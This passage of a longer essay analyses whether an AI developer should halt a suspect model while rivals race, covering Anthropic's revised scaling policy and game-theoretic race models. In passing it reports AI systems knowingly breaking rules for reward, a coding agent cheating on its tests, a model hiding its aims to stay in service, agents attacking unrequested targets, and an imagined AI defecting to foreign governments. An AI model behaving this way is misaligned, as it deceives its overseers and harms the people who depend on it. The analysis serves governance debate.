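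In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) described three further difficulties. It could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation. And no single company could probably provide some of the safeguards Anthropic had promised for later models, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was blunter in an interview quoted by Futurism, saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

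Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives the most detailed defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Writing in a personal capacity, he argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He doesn't expect governments to take notice either. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer may spend a long time unable to show either, and Karnofsky thinks outsiders would mostly regard a pause during that time as crying wolf.

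Karnofsky also describes how the old rule affected the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold would have forced a pause or slowdown with little visible public benefit, so staff were under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not think they made unreasonable calls, but his account is first-hand evidence that the prospect of a damaging pause can distort the search for warning signs, as the decision model predicts. Anthropic addressed this by removing the automatic requirement to pause or slow down. It could instead have kept the requirement and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

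### The criticism

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They disagree with Karnofsky about how outsiders would respond to a pause. They think a pause is a credible signal because it is expensive, and that it could have prompted others to act, whereas a published report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and deploys anyway would not. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without adopting its new reporting requirements.

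Even so, they are mildly in favour. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought the company was likely to pause.

Others felt misled when Anthropic withdrew its promise to delay "if needed". Karnofsky says that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replies that it would be odd to read the earlier promise as lapsing whenever other groups did not delay. The 2023 policy supports the commenter, because its written exception covered only an extreme emergency, but the versions from October 2024 on support Karnofsky. Anyone who relied on the original promise had reason to feel let down, though Anthropic had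 weakened it more than a year before withdrawing it.

### Other companies' clauses about rivals

Two other leading developers take rivals' behavior into account in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework say that some safeguards do little good unless the whole field adopts them, and that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others follow. They don't include a list of conditions like OpenAI's. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions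 to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

The starting point in these clauses matters because it applies when nobody knows quite what the others are doing. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax, but now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

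If clauses of this kind let each company relax its safeguards because another has, a mistaken belief about one competitor could loosen safeguards across the industry. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the developer it is responding to limits this, since two companies cannot both be the stricter one. But the requirement is only relative, so if the rival is careless, OpenAI's safeguards could still fall to just above the rival's low level.

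### The national-security case

When the rivals are states, the argument also depends on the premise that restraint binds the United States more than China. Dodge and Hochberg object to AI treaties on this basis. Bessent applied the same distrust to a halt without a treaty when he remarked that the Chinese would not pause, and Johnson opposed a moratorium on similar grounds.

Those who take this position fear what a rival could do with a large lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists the possibilities that strategists discuss: new kinds of weapons, devastating cyberattacks, and highly effective foreign influence operations. In the extreme case, a country would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get its way on every important matter indefinitely. If falling behind means losing the country's independence, a government might reasonably keep a suspect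 system running despite risks it would never otherwise accept.

The claim that restraint binds the two countries unequally is plausible for domestic law. American companies that broke a statutory halt would face courts, journalists and their own employees, while a secret Chinese programme would face much less of this. The claim is weaker for promises between governments. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the country, and they point out that a later administration may have different aims. They are discussing promises not to misuse powerful AI, but a promise to pause would have the same weakness. Beijing, too, has grounds to think that an agreement would bind only one side.

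Competition between companies also intensifies the rivalry between states. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power. When a company speeds up to stay ahead of a competitor in the same city, Beijing may therefore think the United States is extending its lead.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the argument a mathematical form. Two states compete to deploy the first artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all human cognitive work. The race ends when one of them deploys, at a cost of I. With probability q the system is aligned and yields a value of V, of which the slower side gets a share S. With probability 1 − q it is misaligned, and both sides suffer a loss of D, whoever deployed it. More time spent on safety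 research raises q, with diminishing returns. The expected payoffs are:

deploying first: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

letting the rival deploy first: SqV − (1 − q)D

Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, so S is about zero. The expected catastrophe, (1 − q)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a side compares them. Going first is therefore better than going second whenever V exceeds I/q, however large D is. But going first yields a positive return only if V exceeds (I + (1 − q)D)/q, which is higher. Tan calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*. Within it, each side deploys its system despite expecting a net loss, because it expects a larger loss if the rival deploys first.

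Suppose that I = 10, D = 200 and q = 0.8. The suicide region then runs from V = 12.5 to V = 62.5. If V is 50, a side that deploys first expects to lose 10, while a side that lets the rival go first expects to lose 40. Doubling D raises the top of the region to 112.5 and leaves the bottom unchanged, so a worse catastrophe makes reckless deployment possible over a wider range of V. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds back its missiles can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it less willing to strike first.

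The table applies the two payoff formulas to some variations, all with V = 50.

| Case | Deploying first | Letting the rival go first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | −10 | −40 | Deploy |
| Catastrophe twice as costly | −50 | −80 | Deploy |
| Both sides' systems only 50% likely to be aligned | −85 | −100 | Deploy |
| Own system 80% likely to be aligned, rival's 70% | −10 | −60 | Deploy |
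| Own system 60% likely to be aligned, rival's 80% | −60 | −40 | Wait |
| Whoever deploys first owes a further 400 after a catastrophe | −90 | −40 | Wait |
| The slower side gets 40% of the value | −26 | −24 | Wait |

Warnings about a fault that both systems share have little effect here. A side would prefer to let its rival go first only if it were more than 80 percent sure of misalignment, and then only because the prize had become too unlikely to justify the cost of deployment. Tan concludes that even a real disaster that left survivors would not slow the race.

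Evidence against one side's system alone has a much larger effect. If a state believes its own system is safer than its rival's, the gap in safety multiplied by D is an extra reason to deploy, which Tan calls the *saviour premium*. For the owner of a suspect system, the same term counts against deploying. If its system is 60 percent likely to be aligned and the rival's is 80 percent likely, it does better to let the rival go first, and a larger D strengthens that conclusion. Under the model, running a suspect system is therefore justified only if the rival's is about as likely to be faulty.

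Tan proposes two remedies. *Private liability* would charge the side that deployed a misaligned system 2D, which Tan calculates as the loss to both sides together, so that the catastrophe no longer cancels out. *Prize-sharing* would guarantee the slower side part of the benefits, for instance by agreeing to share windfall profits. In the example, the incentive to go first disappears once the slower side's share exceeds 37.5 percent. Eliminating the suicide region requires a share of about 44 percent, and this requirement approaches half as D grows.

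Both remedies need someone to enforce them. Tan acknowledges that nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone, but argues that the prospect of paying for a survivable failure still deters a developer, who cannot know beforehand how severe a failure would be. That could work for companies under one legal system, but no court could force the United States or China to pay such damages.

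The model's main weakness is that it never compares deploying with the outcome in which neither side deploys. In the example that outcome is worth zero, which is better than losing 10. A side confident that its rival would wait would therefore wait too. This holds throughout the suicide region, where deploying has a negative return by definition. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way, and contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the danger is large enough. The two models differ in what each side expects the other to do. In the suicide region, either side might deploy first because of a false report that the other was about to.

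### Whether the premises hold

Whether a stop gives a rival the lead depends on its length, and a developer well ahead of its rival can investigate a suspect system for a while without losing first place. Karnofsky argues against a much longer pause, potentially of years, while a company builds defences that may not be achievable at all. That argument is persuasive on its own terms, but it is not a reason to refuse a short stop to find out what is wrong with a particular model. Patell and Guest do mention that even a short stop might put a developer at a serious disadvantage, because small leads in AI may compound into large ones.

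The claim that rivals would continue is believable, but the evidence for it is thin. Karnofsky is confident that some companies would exploit a pause but declines to name them. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. If he is right, some rivals would not want even a mutual stop. They could change their minds if they saw evidence that their own systems had the same fault, but a developer that continues without disclosing what it found gives them no such evidence.

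The premise that the winner takes everything is the most doubtful. Patell and Guest say it is "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage is possible. To gain one, a country would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to an acceptable level, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. If a state in second place keeps its deterrent and much of its economy, S is well above zero and there is less pressure to deploy first.

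Pursuing such an advantage is also dangerous if others merely believe in it. Patell and Guest warn that a government that feared for its country's survival might start a preventive war, even at the risk of nuclear escalation. Analysts differ widely on how likely this is. The national-security case includes the danger of falling behind, but a full account would also have to include the risk that appearing to pull ahead provokes such a war.

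### Who gains from the argument

AI companies profit from the conclusion that they should not stop alone, because continuing brings in revenue. That revenue matters even more to a company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was later in 2026. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. He replies that he does not value business goals for their own sake. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", because rules that burden a company heavily but add little safety provoke a backlash and take safety staff away from more useful work.

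Anthropic's rules also address the argument that rivals pose the risk anyway. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on that argument, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. The report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. These rules make the argument harder to use casually, but Williams and Freund point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and must get an outside review only under narrow conditions.

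How a company acts on regulation is a better test of its motives. A developer that would like to stop but would lose too much by stopping alone should work hard for rules that bind everyone, since those would remove that loss. Williams and Freund judge that Anthropic does less for such rules than its own reasoning requires, though they allow for the political climate. The test is imperfect because an established company may also want regulation that burdens newcomers.

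A developer may sincerely believe that its own system is safer and still be wrong. Tan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has justified racing to the frontier as a way to influence the industry's safety standards, and that Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. In the numerical example, a side that thinks its system is ten percentage points more likely to be aligned than its rival's has an extra incentive of 20 to deploy first. If both sides think this, both have the extra incentive, even though at least one of them must be mistaken.

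## The view that a misaligned system is no asset to its owner

A developer that shuts down a misaligned system may not be giving up something that was on its side, as the comparison with disarmament assumes it is. Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) likens a misaligned AI to "a missile that explodes while it's still on the launch pad". If its operators tell it to break into an enemy's servers, it may break into its operators' servers instead, because that is the easier way to seize control of its own reward. On this view, it would not matter if China built such a system first.

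A disobedient system could even strengthen the rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagines an AI sending its source code to foreign governments and promising to help them dominate the world. The physicist Anthony Aguirre similarly writes in the subtitle of "Control Inversion", an essay on the site Keep the Future Human, that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

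If this view is right, stopping loses the developer its lead only if the system was sound, so the false-alarm rule applies. In the earlier example of a close rivalry (L = 100, C = 40, a = 0.5), that lowers the evidence threshold from 80 to 44 percent. The difference is greater when stopping averts less. At a = 0.25 the fixed-cost threshold is 160 percent, so no evidence could justify a stop, while the false-alarm threshold is 62 percent. But the view does not determine a, and at a = 0 even the false-alarm threshold reaches 100 percent. People who agree that a misaligned system is worthless can therefore still disagree about whether to stop alone.

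### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) begin *The Manhattan Trap* by granting their opponents' premises. Americans who want to race for *superintelligence* (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) assume it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

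Katzke and Futerman reply that a system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm its owner's forces if it escaped control. The system would give its owner a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene, and growth that fast would leave little time to work out how to control it. The assumption of a decisive advantage therefore implies that losing control would be both more harmful and more likely.

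They add two dangers that would remain even if the system were perfectly aligned. A rival might attack the data centres before the project was finished, and the few people in charge of a finished system could use it to overthrow democracy at home. Both dangers reduce the value of an aligned system to the country that builds it, and so reduce C.

The argument does not by itself produce a low evidence threshold. It does imply that anyone who sets C very high, on the ground that superintelligence would be decisive, must also raise L. *Against racing to AGI* raises the same doubt as Patell and Guest about whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and C is smaller without that advantage. A supporter of racing can still defend a middle case, in which a system is powerful enough to be frightening in a rival's hands but too limited to do comparable damage by itself. A model that excels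 at cyberattacks but needs human direction might fit.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma* rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by stopping if the other stops and by racing if the other races. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both stop and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) Stopping alone is a mistake, since that side gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by racing. But a side needs very little trust to stop, because with these payoffs it should do so if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

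Another of their examples shows why a selfish state might still run a dangerous system. The United States is about to finish a superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 percent. It thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would mean either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the United States regards those two outcomes as equally bad, it should go ahead.

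In the same example, the United States should stop once its estimate of its own risk exceeds 20 percent. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 would raise the estimate to that threshold. If the United States were 80 percent sure that China would finish, it would need evidence with a ratio of 36 to justify stopping.

### The Selfish Moratorium

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, drops the assumption that losing control and losing to the rival are equally bad. A missile mainly hurts its target, and the danger to its owner is retaliation. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger both sides directly, and its developer might have created "a new, superior rival, rather than a tool". A state that cares only about itself could therefore prefer defeat to a reckless victory.

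Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, supply the model behind the essay. Two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and equals 1 if the winner takes everything. Loss of control costs both states K, which can be far greater than 1. If s is the probability that a state's own system would be safe and r the probability that its rival's would be, the state expects

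(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)K] + (chance of losing) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)K]

Pausing makes a system perfectly safe, while racing leaves a 15 percent risk, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on expert surveys. Racing also raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent when an equally capable rival pauses and there is little uncertainty about the technology.

If the winner takes everything, the model gives two thresholds for selfish states. Both are values of K, which is the drop from defeat to loss of control divided by the drop from victory to defeat. When the rival pauses, pausing is the best reply if K is above about 1.6. When the rival races, pausing alone is the best reply only if K is above about 8.9.

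The second threshold varies a good deal with the circumstances. It falls to 5.9 if W is 0.7, and to 2.2 if W stays at 1 but uncertainty about the technology doubles. A state with a modest lead, enough to win an even race 73 percent of the time, should stop alone once K reaches 4.3, but its follower should not until K reaches 13.4. With a larger lead, the leader pauses at some values of K while the follower races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call *Subversion*.

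The case for stopping alone generously assumes that a state that pauses while an equally matched rival races still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and that its system is certain to be safe if it wins. A developer that shelves a suspect system has no such guarantee. If pausing alone meant certain defeat, no value of K would be high enough to justify it, because the rival's system would carry the same 15 percent risk whatever the state did.

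The essay acknowledges that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain more than they risk. It argues that perceptions are shifting, citing polls, open letters and the creation of government safety institutes. Two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the best-known call for a pause in 2023.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

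*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives conditions for both kinds of game. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to succeed gets A, the second gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

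Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) but also brings it a loss of c. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger, and a coordination game with the same best replies as a trust dilemma if the loss is larger. In both cases, a country does better to accelerate if its rival does, because it bears c either way and slowing down only reduces its chance of coming first.

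*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result with a probability of catastrophe. Winning with an aligned system is worth V, losing to one is worth −V, and a misaligned winner costs everyone D. If both sides build, each has an even chance of winning. With p as the chance that the winner's system is misaligned, the payoffs are:

both stop: 0

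continue alone: (1 − p)V − pD

stop alone: −(1 − p)V − pD

both continue: −pD

If the rival stops, stopping is better once p exceeds V/(V + D). That threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. If the rival continues, stopping alone is never better unless catastrophe is certain, because the expected loss from catastrophe, pD, is part of the payoff for both choices and cancels, as it did in Tan's model of the suicide region.

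The post responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that a state can hold nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. A state that paused could not retaliate if its rival secretly built an aligned superintelligence. Ash therefore thinks mutual restraint works only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

The post is right that a much lower chance can be enough, but Ash's worry about secret building still applies. Under the post's payoffs, a side should stop only if its confidence that the other will stop is at least (1 − p)V/(pD). If D is nine times V, a side must be nearly certain when p is just above 10 percent, but it needs only 44 percent confidence when p is 20 percent and 11 percent when p is 50 percent. Stronger evidence of a shared danger therefore reduces the trust needed for a joint stop.

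The table shows what one side receives in each model. It uses A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25 for Abraham and colleagues, V = 1 and D = 9 for the LessWrong post, and equally capable states with W = 1 for Roussel and colleagues. "Match the rival" means stopping if the rival stops and continuing if it continues.

| Model | Both stop | Continue alone | Stop alone | Both continue | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
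| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Match the rival |
| Abraham and colleagues, c = 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Continue either way |
| Abraham and colleagues, c = 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Match the rival |
| LessWrong post, p = 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −1.40 | −0.45 | Continue either way |
| LessWrong post, p = 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −2.60 | −1.80 | Match the rival |
| Roussel and colleagues, K = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Continue either way |
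| Roussel and colleagues, K = 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Match the rival |
| Roussel and colleagues, K = 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Stop either way |

Only the last row supports stopping alone, and there the margin is small. The post assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. In a comment, its author mentions that stopping alone would be supported more widely if either side's system could cause one and faults arose independently. With D nine times V, stopping alone would then be the best reply once p exceeds one in nine, because it removes one of two separate dangers. If the two systems always share a fault, stopping one does not reduce the danger.

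### A suspect system may be sound

A developer that knew its system was disobedient would have little reason to keep it, but this developer only suspects it, and at the 44 percent threshold the system is still more likely than not to be sound. The Center for AI Policy would require an owner to be very confident of a system's aims before considering it worth having. The formula supports that standard only if the harm is very large compared with the lead.

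The developer also cannot count on discovering the misalignment in time. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether anyone would detect a misaligned system before it was in control. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same rewarded behaviour.

### A partly misaligned system may still be useful

Misalignment also comes in degrees. Rendall and colleagues note that some current systems knowingly break rules to earn reward. A coding agent that sometimes cheats on its tests still writes a lot of working software, and its owner would lose that output by shutting it down. The Center for AI Policy essay weakens its case by counting ordinary mistakes, such as invented peace treaties, as signs of misalignment. An unreliable system is worth less than a reliable one, but unlike a missile that explodes on the launch pad, it can still be useful to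 its owner.

The threshold formula can take account of this. Let u be the share of the system's strategic value that survives if it is misaligned. Stopping is then better when

p > C/(aL + (1 − u)C)

This becomes the false-alarm rule when u is 0 and the fixed-cost rule when u is 1. In the rivalry example, a system that keeps half its value has a threshold of 57 percent. Mild faults also usually do less harm. If L is only 10 and the system keeps 90 percent of its value, the threshold is far above 100 percent, so the developer should keep the system running while repairing the fault.

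A system that conceals its aims is a harder case. It may work well for months because good work keeps it in service, so a government in a crisis could get real help from it before any harm appeared. During that time u is close to 1 even though L is enormous. The view that such a system is no asset is therefore most convincing over the long term, and a government afraid of losing a war next month may not be planning that far ahead.

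### The rival may not share the fear

In each of these models, both sides have the same estimate of the danger. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation requires a shared assessment of the risk. A rival that thinks its own system is safe will keep it running, which keeps the averted share low. Rendall and colleagues warn that when several parties judge the risk differently, the least cautious one can determine the outcome for everyone.

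Even a rival that sees the danger might accept it. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

Experimental evidence supports the same conclusion. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, explains that each unsafe choice adds only to that company's own risk of losing everything it has earned, including the prize. Two companies that always play safe expect 59 points each. Two that always play unsafe expect 68 each before allowing for the risk, so they do worse than the safe pair if the chance of losing everything exceeds 13 percent.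 Falling behind still drove players towards unsafe development.

However, a trailing player in that game has little to lose, since the worst possible score is zero. Losing control of an AI system could leave a state far worse off than defeat would, so the experiment probably overstates how readily a frightened government would gamble.

It is unclear whether China lacks the fear. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously racing towards superintelligence, at least in public, and Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, according to the LessWrong post. Neither point shows what Beijing would do if an American developer stopped.

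### How much evidence would change the decision

The view affects the decision only when the probability of misalignment lies between the two thresholds. A team that initially put that probability at 2 percent is still below both thresholds after one alarm from the test described earlier, and a second independent alarm takes its estimate above both. A team that started at 10 percent is between them after one alarm, at 69 percent, and should keep its system running only if a misaligned system would retain more than about 80 percent of its value.

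As in Tan's model, it also matters whose system the evidence is about. Suppose that in the LessWrong post's model both systems begin with a 10 percent chance of misalignment, D is nine times V, and a warning sign then appears in the developer's system alone. Stopping alone becomes the developer's best reply once its system's risk passes 28 percent, because a victory for that system would be worse for the developer, on average, than a victory for the rival. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 3.5 raises the risk from 10 to 28 percent. One alarm from the earlier test has a ratio of 20, and even four of the coding agent's file deletions would be enough.

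The model of Roussel and colleagues is even more sensitive. With K = 5 and the odds of winning held fixed, the developer should stop alone if its own risk rises from 15 to about 19 percent while its rival's stays the same. If the warning applies equally to both systems, the threshold rises to about 23 percent, and in the LessWrong model no warning short of certainty is enough. A developer that finds a fault therefore needs to learn early whether its rival's system is likely to share it.

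## The view that a lead can be spent on caution

Learning whether a rival shares the fault takes time, and a developer that is ahead has some to spare. If its nearest rival is six months behind, it can switch off a suspect system for five months, investigate it, and still be ahead when it restarts the system. People who hold this view accept that falling behind would be a serious loss, but argue that a stop shorter than the lead only reduces the lead. Anthropic's current policy includes a version of this idea, as the company still promises to delay dangerous development while it is clearly and significantly ahead.

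### How the length of a stop changes its cost

The earlier examples used a single cost for stopping. Suppose instead that the developer loses 2 units of revenue and service for each month the system is off, and another 30 if the rival overtakes it. With a six-month lead, L = 100 and a = 0.5, the evidence threshold depends heavily on how long the stop lasts.

| Length of stop | Cost of stopping (C) | Threshold, fixed-cost rule | Threshold, false-alarm rule |
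|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 months | 6 | 12% | 11% |
| 5 months | 10 | 20% | 17% |
| 7 months | 44 | 88% | 47% |

An alarm from the test described earlier raises a team's estimate of the chance of a fault from 2 to 29 percent. That justifies any stop that ends before the rival catches up, but not the seven-month stop. The test is worth nothing to a team that would lose 40 units by stopping, but about 0.5 units to a team that can deal with the fault in three months.

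Three months may not be enough, though, because a short stop averts harm only if the team finds and repairs the fault before restarting. If three months of work succeeds half the time and the team restarts the system regardless, the averted share falls to 0.25 and the fixed-cost threshold doubles to 24 percent. If the work succeeds one time in four, the threshold rises to 48 percent and the alarm no longer justifies the stop.

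False alarms, which make up most of this test's alarms, also use up the lead. The developer can rebuild its lead only by progressing faster than its rival. If the rival progresses at nine-tenths of the developer's pace, the developer needs 27 months to recover from a three-month stop. The jump in harm at six months also makes short stops look less harmful than they are. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, a lead only improves the odds of winning, so each month of lead lost lowers those odds a little.

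### Making the lead last longer

A developer can save some of its lead by stopping only the most dangerous use of a system. That use may be AI research, where a misaligned system could tamper with its successors. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes two partial stops. Under a *deployment lag*, researchers may use only models at least a certain number of months old. Under a *freeze*, they may not use any model above a chosen level of capability. If the rule covers only internal use, the developer can keep selling its newest model.

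A company that shuts down its newest model can continue research with an older one, so the slowdown depends on how much better the newest model is. If the newest model lets the company do research at 3 times the ordinary pace and its predecessor at 2.5 times, switching to the predecessor slows research by a sixth. If models are improving so quickly that the predecessor manages only 1.5 times, the switch slows research by half. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes a lag of perhaps nine months in using new models for research, and counts this effect as a merit because the lag would slow research most when progress is fastest and riskiest. The lag would also postpone when a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself, since an older model may have the same fault as the newest one but is less able to act on it.

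Governments can also lengthen the lead by slowing the rival. If export controls on advanced chips cut the rival's pace by a quarter, a six-month advantage lasts eight months. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that frontier AI relies on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives efforts at restraint some leverage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, not a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, extra computing power increasingly works like extra researchers, so the side with more of it could make up lost time. Parrack considers the objections that export controls might fail and that China might pool its chips while the United States could not. If China pooled its chips and three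 American companies split their country's share equally, each company would have only three times as much computing power as the Chinese project.

A leader that stops also gives its followers less to copy. Chinese companies *distil* American models (train their own models on the outputs) and use algorithms that Americans discovered. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. This implies that China, without new American models to learn from, would progress at one-third to two-thirds of its usual pace.

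Theft could wipe out the lead at any time. According to the AI Futures Project, American companies are far from able to keep out state-backed hackers, so China might obtain a superhuman system soon after an American company built one. A country that slowed its research while improving its security could end up with a larger lead when it mattered most.

### Amodei's two essays

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the world might be less safe if the company stopped alone. By September, its chief executive wanted the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (*recursive self-improvement*). The second is an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to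 attack, which persuaded Amodei that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage.

Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. The models of that time could barely deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, which makes extra time more valuable. Amodei thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities and spent it on alignment.

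The September essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
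3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

An American company's closest competitor may be another American company only weeks behind. In that case, it cannot use the country's lead over China to be more cautious unless its domestic competitors slow down too.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, defines pacing in a way that excludes halting training, and calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. On the last point, Amodei adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise concerns whether AI can be built safely in general, so it would not apply if a company found one of its systems badly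 misaligned but still believed that it could build the next one safely.

The second essay also proposes a legal speed limit. A company that produced a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models for 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend that period substantially. The rule would apply to every major new model, whether or not it showed warning signs. Staff would not have to declare a particular system suspect, so they would face less of the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic, although somebody would still have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable. The rule would be hard to enforce by inspecting models alone. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors must be able to see how a company uses its computing power, because the company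 could otherwise do the forbidden research on chips that nobody monitors.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next system by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Investors therefore do not seem to have considered these steps expensive. Critics also considered them small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

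### How much delay each measure produces

The AI Futures Project estimates such delays with a computer model of AI research. The model centres on a feedback loop in which better AI automates more of the research and so produces better AI sooner. An important input is *research taste*, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. The modellers assume a fixed growth path for computing power, run the model with many combinations of the other inputs, and report the median result. When they add a waiting period, research continues with the best AI system whose wait has ended.

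*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the forecasts in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, and they kept only the model runs that matched this figure. They now expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A later milestone, *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task.

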